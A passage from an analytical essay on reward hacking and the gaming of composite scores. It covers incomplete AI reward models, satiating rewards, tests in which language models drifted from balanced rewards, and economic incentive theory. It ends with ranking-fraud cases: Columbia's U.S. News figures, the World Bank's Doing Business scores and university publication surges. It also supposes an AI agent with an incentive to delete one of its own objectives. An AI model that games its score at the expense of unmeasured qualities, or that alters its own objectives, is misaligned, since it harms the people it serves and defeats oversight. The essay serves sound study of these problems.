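The slope matters even less for qualities with no channel. In the resource model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whenever such a quality is above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a quality that has a channel, and so increase its score. If the agent settles anywhere, then, every quality without a channel is at its minimum.

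This proof requires only that the score rise with each counted quality, however slightly. Suppose people value two qualities, a and u, at ln a + ln u, the two share ten units of resources, and the score is ln a.

| Counted quality a | Uncounted quality u | Score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
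| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The last step adds about 0.01 to the score and reduces the value to people by 2.29. The agent still takes it, because the score has no term for the loss of *u*. A penalty on acting of 0.2 per unit of *a* would make the agent stop at exactly 5, but a designer could choose that figure only by already knowing how much of the uncounted quality people wanted to keep.

At a = 9, a is worth about 0.11 per unit to people at the margin, while u is worth 1 per unit and rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this gain in value per unit of resources a quality's sensitivity.

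In the first two rows of the table, up to a = 5, the incomplete score is good for people because they are short of what it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a score built from the most sensitive qualities guarantees an improvement near the current state, so people can keep benefiting if they monitor the agent and update the score as conditions change. The proof assumes an efficient agent, meaning one that never destroys resources for nothing. If an agent might sacrifice a great deal of u for a tiny gain in a, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

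Another remedy is to require the agent not to change any quality its score leaves out. Any rise in a correctly specified score is then a real gain. If the score is also updated regularly, and each update includes the most and the least sensitive quality, the world reaches the best available state. But it is hard to make an agent preserve qualities that nobody has managed to list.

The list may also get longer as AI systems become more capable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts the economics of multitask contracts to reward models and proves that the share of quality an evaluation covers falls towards zero as an AI agent gets more tools. The proof assumes that the qualities worth checking grow with the number of combinations of tools, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. If every pair of tools needed its own check, 10 tools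 would need 45 checks and 100 would need 4,950. The assumption seems reasonable for harmful interactions between tools, although a single broad check, such as whether any customer data left the company, can cover many combinations.

### Diminishing returns and satiation

A logarithmic reward keeps rising with the score, though more and more slowly. Under a satiating rule, raising the score eventually stops helping. With a cap, any increase past a certain score adds no reward. A target is stricter, because going past it reduces the reward.

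In the model of gaming, the rules differ when gaming gets easier. The table shows the score at which gaming stops on a channel with a weight of 1 and low real quality. The capped rule adds one point per unit up to a score of 2, and the target rule is −(m − 2)²/2.

| Cost per unit of gaming | Logarithm | Cap at 2 | Target of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 2 | 1.995 |
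| 0 | no limit | anywhere from 2 up | 2 |

Satiation therefore guarantees a limit on the measured score however easy gaming becomes, which diminishing returns do not. The limit applies to the total score rather than the part that comes from gaming, so when a channel with a real quality of 0.2 reaches a score of 2, most of that score can still come from gaming. Satiation also removes the incentive for real improvement beyond the limit.

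The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not cover satiating scores, because such scores do not always rise. If the agent in their kind of world had a target of 5 for the counted quality, it would have no reason after reaching 5 to take resources from the uncounted quality, or to protect it. A cap at 5 would leave the agent indifferent between the best row of the table and the worst. If the designer set the target at 9 by mistake, the agent would go to 9 and stay there, where the value to people is 2.20.

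Also, an optimiser that gains nothing from a larger quantity can still keep working to be more certain that it has the right amount. Suppose a warehouse system earns its full reward when exactly 100 parts are on the shelf. After counting them, it might still recount them, guard them or install better sensors to raise the probability of a correct total from 99.9% to 99.99%. Expected reward rises in proportion to that probability, so returns on certainty don't diminish unless the designer adds a penalty for the effort.

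The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems need both rewards that satiate and rewards with diminishing returns, for different kinds of goal. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) describe satiation as suited to the bounded needs of living things, which have to keep variables such as temperature within a range (homeostasis). Too much harms the need the agent was serving. Diminishing returns suit goals that are mostly means to other ends and have no natural limit, such as accumulating resources. Economists usually describe these goals with concave functions, because people tend to prefer a fair amount of everything to extremes of a few things.

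A mathematical version of the homeostatic goal appears in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). The agent maximises

−E‖x − x*‖^q

where x is the vector of levels it reaches, x* is the set point, E is the average over possible outcomes and q (here an exponent, not quality) is at least 1. With ordinary distance and an exponent of 2, the penalty is the sum of the squared deviations. Being 10 units off on one need costs 100, while being 1 unit off on each of ten needs costs 10. An agent with this goal attends first to whichever need is furthest from its set point, so the formula builds in the balancing that premise 2 describes.

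Specifying a reward with diminishing returns does not ensure that an agent follows it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one simulation, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two stocks, which start at 110 and 120. The reward for each stock is the increase in its logarithm, to base 1.01, and a separate penalty applies if the model lets the stocks drift apart. The model sees every reward as text after each step.

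The reward strongly favours balance. Putting everything into the first stock for 100 steps would earn about 232 in logarithmic rewards, compared with 337 for an even division, and would incur an imbalance penalty of 494 at the last step alone. The models often began sensibly, and some runs went well to the end, but in others they switched after tens of steps to maximising one stock and ignoring the other. In the homeostatic simulations, they similarly pushed levels far past the set point.

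Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that this isn't strictly gaming, because the models lost reward by doing it. Neither model had been trained on these rewards, and both are now old and were small for their time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current systems and no evidence about what optimising a concave reward produces. It does separate two questions that are often treated as one in the argument for diminishing returns: which behaviour a rule favours, and whether a given agent will behave that way.

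### Are several objectives safer than one?

Pihlakas's proposal is part of a wider argument for giving AI systems many objectives. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can act as a safety check on the others. A system that pursued only human happiness might keep people in comfortable captivity. If it also had an objective for human autonomy, with a concave transform that magnified losses, the loss of autonomy would lower its total score by more than the extra happiness raised it.

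A commenter on the essay asked whether this was really different from having one complicated objective, since the agent still maximises a single number computed from the list. The commenter is right about that, so everything in the model of gaming applies. The commenter also noted that keeping the scores separate lets people inspect them individually and change the combining function while the system is running. These advantages help with oversight, and a plain sum would offer them too.

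Participants in online discussions of AI alignment have also objected that having several objectives doesn't make a system safer by default. If only one of its thousand goals concerns human welfare, people may get a very small share of the available resources. A goal that gets human welfare slightly wrong could also be as dangerous as one that ignores it. The reply is that getting some of a system's motives right should be easier than getting all of them right, and that having more goals raises the chance that some are good.

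Diminishing returns partly address the first half of the objection. Suppose a thousand equally weighted goals compete for the same resources. An optimiser maximising a plain sum gives everything to the goal that yields the most per unit of resource, while one maximising a sum of logarithms gives each goal a thousandth. If people need little, a thousandth of a very large total may be plenty, but if value grows in proportion to resources, they lose 99.9% of the value they could have had. Diminishing returns don't help with the second half, because a distorted version of human welfare also gets a thousandth of the resources, and the system uses them to pursue the distortion.

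Smith and colleagues list several difficulties. The designer has to put the objectives on comparable scales and choose a zero point for each. More objectives can balance out in many more ways, which may make the system's behaviour harder to predict. An agent whose values conflict strongly might also have an incentive to modify or remove one of them, and steep penalties near zero would strengthen that incentive. If each objective is scored by its natural logarithm, two objectives at 5 and 0.1 have a total of −0.69, and deleting the second would raise the total to 1.61. The agent has this incentive only if it judges the deletion by the total it would receive afterwards. If it used its present objectives instead, it would expect a loss.

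### Each output or the average

A concave rule can reward different behaviour depending on whether it is applied to each output or to averages over many outputs. Suppose one policy alternates between outputs scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two channels, while another always scores (0.5, 0.5). Both average 0.5 on each channel, so any rule applied to the averages scores them equally. Applied to each output, the minimum gives the alternating policy 0 and the steady one 0.5, and the sum of square roots gives them 1 and 1.41. A plain sum gives both policies 1 whether it is applied to each output or to the averages.

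Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) say in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the choice between judging average results and judging each result should depend on how people experience them. A commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average is a suitable measure. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be satisfactory. A patient usually gets only one chance at a treatment, so a good average doesn't help if that treatment fails.

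Users of language models are mostly in the patient's position. If one person gets a dangerous answer and another gets a useless refusal, neither has an acceptable answer, even if helpfulness and harmlessness are both good on average. Composite indices usually average across people first and then combine the measures. The Human Development Index, for example, takes a geometric mean of national averages. This penalises imbalance between the averages but not between people, so a country where half the people have the money and the other half have the health can score the same as one where everybody has a moderate amount of both.

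Under a rule on averages, an optimiser can produce some outputs that exploit one channel and ignore quality, and others that exploit a second channel, as long as the averages stay balanced. A concave rule on each output penalises these lopsided outputs, but not an output that games all its channels at once.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the designer must also choose whether to transform each step's reward or the total. Hayes and colleagues explain that many standard learning methods cannot handle a non-linear function of the total. Those methods add the reward received so far to the best expected future reward, but under diminishing returns the value of future reward depends on how much the agent already has. The stock simulation in *BioBlue* avoids this problem by showing the agent the running totals and rewarding the increase in each total's logarithm. For each total, these rewards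 sum to the logarithm of its final value minus the logarithm of its starting value.

Applying diminishing returns to each step's reward separately can make gaming worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose real goal gives a large reward M but requires a long journey back each time. The score also gives some credit for reaching an intermediate goal that is valuable only as a means. The agent can collect an average of M/20 by staying at the intermediate goal, so it never goes on to the real one.

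A logarithm would increase the relative advantage of staying put here, because it shrinks the rare large reward far more than the frequent small ones. Suppose that M is 1,000 and that each visit to the real goal takes 40 steps in all. Visiting the real goal then earns an average of 25 per step, while staying put earns 50. If the designer replaces each step's reward r with ln(1 + r), the averages become 0.17 and 3.9, so the ratio in favour of staying put rises from 2 to 1 to about 23 to 1.

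The opposite happens if the designer tracks the two goals as separate channels and takes the logarithm of one plus each running total. Staying put for all 80 steps would earn 8.3, while spending 40 at the intermediate goal and 40 on a visit to the real one would earn 14.5.

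## What incentive theory says about scores that can be manipulated

In the model of gaming costs, real work and faking on a single channel count toward the same score, so no curve applied to that score can favour one over the other. Using several channels can help, because real work often raises more than one of them while a trick may raise only one. Economists and computer scientists have studied when a rule for combining channels can use that difference, and whether a non-linear rule can induce honest effort where a weighted sum cannot.

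### When part of the job goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers also cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

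In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured activity and an unmeasured one, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of the measured one. If measurement is exact and the agent does some of both, the best bonus per unit is

a = B₁ − B₂ · d

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured activity, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose both activities are worth 1 per hour. If an hour of drilling displaces half an hour of creative teaching, the best bonus is 0.5, and if it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. When the unmeasured activity is worth even more, the formula gives a negative bonus. But teachers can usually lower test scores without any effort, so a penalty for high scores would be easy to exploit, and zero is again the best choice.

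Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result for a building contractor whose speed the homeowner can measure but whose care the homeowner cannot. If a job done without care is worthless, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Suppose the contractor is happy to work ten hours without extra pay, and the job's value is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to spend five hours on each, which gives a value of 25. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts all the time into speed and the value is zero.

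A curved bonus would do no better than a fixed wage, which already allows the best division of the contractor's ten hours. Care doesn't affect pay under any formula, so the contractor gives it only the hours left after working on speed. This result assumes that both activities are equally tiring per hour and that people do some work willingly. In language-model training, the closest thing to this willingness is the starting model's existing behaviour, which the KL penalty partly preserves.

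### Paying only for joint success

Suppose now that every task has a score. An agent who can move effort freely between tasks will work on several of them only if an extra unit of effort earns the same reward on each. A weighted sum rewards each task at a constant rate, so an agent with even a slight preference for one task may drop the others.

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study an agent for whom the tasks are substitutes and an employer for whom they are complements. Each task either succeeds or fails, and only the agent knows which task he or she prefers. In this model, the best pay scheme must make the tasks complements for the agent too. It typically reserves large rewards for success on several tasks at once, and it is often non-monotone, meaning that a better result can bring lower pay.

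Paying an employee only for succeeding at two tasks together can keep them from neglecting one. For example, an employee has one unit of effort to divide between selling and customer service, and the chance of success at each equals the effort spent on it. Effort costs the employee 1 per unit on the preferred task and 1.2 on the other. If the employer pays 10 for each success, the employee puts all the effort into the preferred task and always fails at the other. If the employer pays 40 only for succeeding at both, the employee splits the effort almost exactly in half and succeeds at both a quarter of the time. Expected pay is 10 either way, and the employer doesn't need to know which task the employee prefers.

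The joint bonus is a conjunctive rule, and it works here because the employee can only choose where to put real effort. An employee who could fake a success would have more reason to do so under the joint bonus than under separate ones. After succeeding at selling, the employee would earn another 40 by faking a success at customer service under the joint bonus, compared with 10 under separate bonuses.

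### What a weighted sum can already do

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove a theorem that seems to make it unnecessary to combine scores with diminishing returns. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among actions, some honest and some not. Each action raises one or more scores, possibly with diminishing returns to effort, and the evaluator sees only the scores. The theorem covers monotone rules, which never penalise higher scores and always leave at least one score worth raising. If any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, some weighted sum of the scores can too.

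The main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or look up homework answers online. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test score, and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework score. But matching the gains from an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total, so with equal weights studying earns more than cheating or copying. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds, but at 70% the student would cheat.

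A graph with the test score on one axis and the homework score on the other shows why a curve adds nothing here. Each way of spending the hour is a point on the graph. Because the student can divide the hour in any proportion, the points fill a solid region without dents, and studying is one of its outer corners. Under a weighted sum, points that earn the same grade lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Lines further out represent higher grades, so the student's best choice is where the furthest line that still reaches the region touches it. Because the region has no dents, every point on its outer edge, including studying, is a best choice under some set of weights.

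No rule that rewards higher scores can make honest effort the best choice if its scores fall inside the edge of what is achievable. Suppose cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour to a different score, instead of 3. Half an hour of each would add 2.5 to both scores, while an hour of studying would add only 2 to both, so any such rule would favour the tricks. A weighted sum is therefore enough when honest effort is on the edge, and a curve doesn't help when it is inside.

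The argument works only if the region has no dents, so the agent must be able to mix actions. Suppose the student has to choose one method for the whole course, and studying adds only 1.4 to each score, while each trick adds 3 to one score and nothing to the other. Under every weighted sum, one of the tricks gives at least 1.5, so the student never studies. Grading by the lower of the two scores would make the student study, because each trick leaves one score at zero. But if the student could switch tricks halfway through, both scores would reach 1.5, and the student would choose the tricks under that rule too. An optimiser judged only on its average scores over many outputs can mix tricks in the same way.

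Under the theorem, a rule also succeeds if the intended effort only ties for best. When two honest tasks each earn one point per hour, an equally weighted sum gives the agent the same score whether it does both or only one. A sum of logarithms gives an even split a strictly higher score than any other split.

### An evaluator who doesn't know the tricks

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort turns into scores. Choosing the correct weights requires this knowledge, and the weights may differ from one person to the next. The theorem covers a single agent or a group of identical agents, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave mixed groups as an open question.

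Suppose an hour of cheating on tests raises Anna's test score by 5 points, and an hour of copying homework raises her homework score by 2. For Ben, cheating adds 2 points and copying adds 5. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score for both students. Anna studies only if the test counts for at most 40% of the grade, and Ben only if it counts for at least 60%, so no weighting gets both of them to study.

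| Rule | Anna's hour | Ben's hour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | all cheating | all copying |
| 35% test, 65% homework | all studying | all copying |
| Geometric mean | 50 minutes studying, 10 cheating | 50 minutes studying, 10 copying |
| Lower of the two scores | all studying | all studying |

Here a non-linear rule induces honest effort where no weighted sum can, because each student has one score that is hard to fake, and the rule makes that score count without the teacher having to know which one it is. This also explains how the theorem can be consistent with the findings of MacDonald and Marx, whose employer doesn't know which task the agent prefers.

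Uncertainty about what an agent can do can favour linear contracts over curved ones. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) report in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that the economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a linear contract is the safest choice for an employer who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst case. But Carroll's employer wants the measured output itself, and the agent may have unknown ways to slack but cannot fake output. The result therefore has little bearing on scores that people can inflate.

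### Hiding the weights

Letting each student choose the weights would not solve the problem of Anna and Ben, because Anna would choose a heavy weight on the test and then cheat. Ederer and colleagues prove a similar result for employees. In their model, the employer wants a balance of two useful tasks, but each employee finds one of them easier, and only the employee knows which. Their paper uses "gaming" to mean concentrating on the easier task, which is a broader sense than faking a score.

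An employer who wants an employee to do both tasks under a linear contract has to pay more for the one that the employee finds harder. But that contract is even more attractive to a colleague who finds the better-paid task easy, and that colleague will do only that task. Ederer and colleagues show that no menu of linear contracts with published weights gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks, however small the difference in difficulty.

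Their remedy is to keep the weights uncertain. The employer announces that a coin flip after the work is done will decide which task earns the higher rate. An employee who dislikes risk then does some of both as insurance. Jeremy Bentham used the same idea in 1830 when he argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider secrecy a weak defence because people can work out a hidden rule from its decisions. A coin flip avoids that problem because there is nothing to discover in advance.

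The more risk-averse the employee is, the more evenly the coin flip leads them to split their work. Suppose the flip decides which of the two tasks earns a rate of 1, the other earns nothing, and the harder task takes 1.5 times as much effort per unit. Under Ederer and colleagues' formula, an employee with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 does only the easier task. That task's share of the work falls to 78% at a coefficient of 2, 65% at 4, and 58% at 8.

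An employee who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average of the possible weights, so choosing between them by coin flip doesn't change how the employee behaves. Likewise, a standard training algorithm maximises expected reward, so if a developer drew the channel weights at random for each response, the model would in effect be optimising a weighted sum with the average weights.

Random weights and diminishing returns are closely related. Suppose the value of money to an employee is its logarithm, and a coin flip decides whether pay equals the score on task 1, x₁, or the score on task 2, x₂. The expected value to the employee is ½ ln x₁ + ½ ln x₂, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two scores. The diminishing returns here come from the employee's dislike of risk, but an employer could get the same balance by building diminishing returns into a published pay formula.

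Ederer and colleagues accept that a non-linear contract with no randomness could create the same incentives at lower cost, because the employer would not have to compensate employees for the added risk. They prefer random linear contracts because people find complicated formulas hard to understand, and they cite an experiment in which people facing complex pay schemes made worse choices about effort. This is a good reason to be cautious with employees, but it applies less to a training algorithm, which doesn't need to understand the formula.

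Published weights are sometimes better for the employer. If the employer knows which task each employee finds easier, a published linear contract gets the same effort with less risk. Published weights are also better when the employer doesn't care much about balance, or when employees aren't risk-averse enough for the coin flip to change what they do.

### Giving manipulable scores less weight

Many scores exist to inform a decision rather than to motivate anyone. A lender, for example, wants to predict who will repay. Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2020) studies how to weight several features when people differ in both their natural behaviour and their ability to game each feature. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) reports Ball's finding that, under certain conditions, a designer who can commit to a rule in advance should respond less to every feature than one who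 uses the best prediction given how people behave.

Suppose a designer predicts people's true quality from one feature, an observed score, by multiplying it by a weight w. The score is a person's true quality plus some gaming, and the amount of gaming is the person's gaming ability multiplied by w. Quality and gaming ability vary independently, each with a variance of 1. A designer who keeps refitting the weight to the latest data settles at 0.68, where w = 1/(1 + w²). Committing to a weight of 0.59 would reduce the average squared error from 0.32 to 0.29. Slightly lowering the weight barely changes how well the prediction fits existing behaviour, but it reduces the gaming that distorts the score.

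The harm here comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone gamed equally, all scores would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. Lowering the weight also leaves the rule linear, so its benefit doesn't come from diminishing returns. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the related point that when employees can waste effort on manipulating a measure, the best strength of incentive balances that waste against the extra real work the incentive produces.

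A non-linear rule can itself make a score less informative. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an agent who reports a probability and is paid for accuracy, such as an AI system reporting its confidence in its own work. The report also determines the chance that some action is approved. If that chance is not linear in the report, the agent has a reason to misreport. Yet the paper proves that, whenever perfect screening is possible, the best approval rule is never linear. Approving every report above a well-chosen cut-off can sort agents as accurately as if the designer could see their real beliefs, even though some exaggerate.

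### When no rule is enough

If the same student can gain 5 points an hour by cheating on the test and 5 by copying homework, no choice of weights or curve makes studying the best way to earn a high grade. A pass mark doesn't help either, because scoring 1 on both takes 30 minutes of studying but only 24 minutes of cheating and copying.

The designer then has to change what the agent can do or what the scores measure. If closer supervision cut both tricks to below 4 points an hour, equal weights would be enough again. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often restrict what people may do when performance is hard to measure. They also recommend splitting jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest with weaker ones.

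Another option is to add a score that honest work also raises. Say the teacher adds an oral exam, so that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of three scores, while faking each score takes a separate trick worth 5 points an hour. Matching an hour of studying then takes 72 minutes of faking, so equal weights are enough to make the student study. In general, if honest work adds h points per hour to every score and each score needs its own trick worth g points per hour, honest work wins under equal weights once there are more than g/h scores.

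This is the strongest support incentive theory gives premise 3, which holds that real improvement is the easiest way to raise the other channels or that each needs a separate exploit. The condition about separate exploits is essential. Suppose one trick, such as charming the teacher who marks all three pieces of work, adds 2.5 points an hour to every score. An hour of charm then raises every score more than an hour of studying does, and adding more scores from the same teacher would not change that.

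## Gaming of rankings that add up their components

Premise 3 depends on how much effort it takes to fake each score, and documented cases from rankings offer some evidence. U.S. News, the World Bank and Times Higher Education have ranked universities or countries by adding up component scores. People have falsified or inflated some of those components, and the World Bank has made enough figures public to recalculate its index with a geometric mean.

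### Columbia University's figures

Columbia University rose from 18th in the U.S. News ranking of national universities in 1988 to second in the 2022 edition, tied with Harvard and MIT. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind this rise. According to *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022), 20% of the score came from a survey of administrators at other universities and 80% from data that each university had collected about itself. Several of Columbia's figures disagreed with information the university had published elsewhere.

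| Component | Weight | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class size: share with under 20 students | 8% for all size bands | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Class size: share with 50 or more | (included above) | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most 96% |
| Full-time faculty | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |

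Most leading universities publish their class sizes on a standard form, the Common Data Set, but Columbia did not, so Thaddeus compiled a spreadsheet of enrolments from the university's online directory of classes. The directory doesn't show which graduate courses undergraduates take, so he calculated a range of estimates, assuming at one end that they took none of these courses and at the other that they took nearly all. He took the figure for full-time faculty from Columbia's report to the federal government, which listed 1,662 part-time teachers outside the medical school, while Columbia had told U.S. News that there were 173.

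U.S. News kept the weights on the class-size bands secret, and Thaddeus suggests this was perhaps to discourage gaming. The secrecy did little to prevent gaming, because anyone could guess that more small classes would raise a school's score.

Two larger components were misleading, though Thaddeus could not show that any figure in them was false. Spending per student had a weight of 10%. Columbia told the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction, while its financial statements showed about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration and another $1.2 billion for patient care. The government report had no entry for patient care. U.S. News multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia, so a dollar recorded as instruction counted about three times as much as a dollar recorded as research.

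The other component was graduation rates, which counted for 22.6%. U.S. News left out transfer students, who made up more than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfer students graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. Including transfers would have lowered the rate to 92% and moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure.

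One false figure may also have raised more than one component. Thaddeus cites the writer Malcolm Gladwell's point that administrators who fill in the survey may rely on the previous year's ranking. If they do, an inflated class-size score in one year helps raise the survey score in the next.

Columbia announced in June 2022 that it would not submit data that year. In September its provost, Mary Boyce, admitted that its figures for class size and faculty degrees were based on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies", according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following controversy, Columbia drops to No. 18 on U.S. News list*. U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th, down 16 places. The drop is a poor measure of how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank, because Columbia had not supplied corrected ones for that edition. Thaddeus called it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was really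 the 18th-best university in the country.

Students also sued, and Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025) reported a preliminary settlement that still needed a judge's approval. It covered about 22,000 former undergraduates, who would each get about $273 if all applied, according to TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025).

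*The Role & Rule of Rankings* (Depo, 2024) describes how U.S. News dropped class size and four other components from its ranking, which ended the reward for misreporting class size. In the latest edition, covered in September by the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Slides to No. 14 in U.S. News National Rankings* (2026), student outcomes have a weight of 57%, up from 40% in the edition that Thaddeus examined. Thaddeus predicted that universities would respond to the emphasis on graduation rates by passing students whose work did not deserve it, but gave no evidence that any had done so.

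### China's score in Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a local company. It scored each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. The overall score was a simple average of the ten, according to Yicai Global's *World Bank ranks China 78th in jobs creation reform report*. In the 2018 edition, China scored 65.3 and came 78th, the same place as the year before. The Bank later concluded that the correct score was 64.5, which would have put China 85th, according to Lokmat Times' *China's position in World Bank doing business report slumps by 7 places*. The 0.8-point difference changed China's rank by seven places because many economies in the middle of the table had similar scores.

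The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. While the Bank was preparing *Doing Business 2018*, it was also negotiating a capital increase in which China was expected to play a key part, and Chinese officials had complained that the ranking did not reflect their reforms.

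With the report almost ready to print and China in 85th place, senior staff first tried to change the method. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two would have raised other countries as well. The team then changed three individual data points, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

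According to Machen and colleagues, the team looked for entries that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the least damage to the rest of the report. A Chinese law on secured loans met both criteria because experts disagreed about its effect, so the team could defend a higher score, and no other country had the same law.

Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. Her adviser Simeon Djankov also denied having a role in revising the report, though the investigators said he had worked with the team on the changes. The investigators found no proof that the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had directly ordered improper changes, and did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing.

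The 2020 edition had similar problems. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved economies. It also left out three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered that country's score by nearly two points. Machen and colleagues concluded that Djankov had ordered the omission.

Employees reported the changes internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left, and the World Bank paused the next edition while it carried out reviews and audits. Many employees had feared losing their jobs or being passed over for promotion if they objected. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events justified his earlier concern about how easily country rankings could be manipulated.

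The Bank ended the report in September 2021 and promised a new approach, according to Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021). Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and publishes separate scores for several areas instead of ranking economies on one overall number.

### Universities with sudden growth in publications

In *Gaming the Metrics* (2025), Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut looked for signs of gaming in the publication records of the 1,000 universities that publish the most. Of these, 98 had extreme growth in output between 2018–19 and 2023–24. Meho selected 18 of the 98, in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because their researchers had also become much less likely to be the first or corresponding author of a paper. Those positions usually go to the people who led the work, so a sharp decline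 suggests that a university is adding its name to research led elsewhere.

The largest increase in output was 965%. *Gaming the Metrics* also reports growing numbers of extremely prolific authors, dense groups of researchers who wrote papers together and cited one another, a high share of papers in journals that databases had dropped, and rising retraction rates.

The evidence of gaming here is weaker than in the other two cases, because nobody has admitted anything and no investigator has examined internal documents. Meho also chose the universities partly for their growth, so that growth is not a finding about them. The retractions and citation networks are stronger evidence because they were not selection criteria. Some of the growth could still reflect real investment in research.

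To monitor such risks, Meho proposed another composite index, the Research Integrity Risk Index. It originally combined a university's retraction rate with its share of papers in delisted journals, and a later version added the share of citations that come from the same university. Kochetkov, in *PREreview of Gaming the Metrics*, praised the method for finding unusual universities but objected that the index weights its components equally, with no evidence to justify those weights or any others. Kochetkov recommended avoiding a composite and checking whether the components are correlated.

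Universities could also game the index in the same way as the rankings it is meant to check. If its components are averaged, a university with many retractions could improve its result by avoiding delisted journals, without addressing what caused the retractions. Leiden Madtrics' *When Impact Signals Become Noisy* describes the index as a way to identify exposure to risk, not as a measure of misconduct, and notes that formal rankings have not adopted it.

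Times Higher Education responded to Meho's concerns in October 2025. *Protecting the integrity of university rankings* (Baty, 2025) explained that the number of papers per member of staff counts for only 5.5% of its world ranking, while measures of research quality and impact count for 30%. The ranking already excluded retracted articles and delisted journals, so neither could directly raise a university's score. Baty was less willing to exclude self-citations, because researchers often have good reason to build on their own earlier work. Times Higher Education has since announced its cap on them.

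Baty also argued that 17 indicators and three sources of data make manipulation "particularly tricky". This argument relies on the condition in premise 3 that each indicator needs a separate trick. But a group of researchers who put one another's names on papers and then cite those papers can raise their paper and citation counts together.

None of this has clearly ended the practices Meho describes. India's national rankings did penalise retractions for the first time in 2025, according to coverage listed on the American University of Beirut's *In the Media* page.

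### The same fakes under a geometric mean

Suppose a school scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three equally weighted components. Adding 0.1 to either the second or the third score raises the arithmetic mean by 0.033. The geometric mean, which starts at 0.6, rises by 0.024 if the school inflates the second score by 0.1 and by 0.060 if it inflates the third by the same amount. As in the model of gaming costs, the school gains more by inflating a weak score than a strong one. A small fake increase raises the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean if the component's score is below the school's geometric mean of 0.6, and less if it is above.

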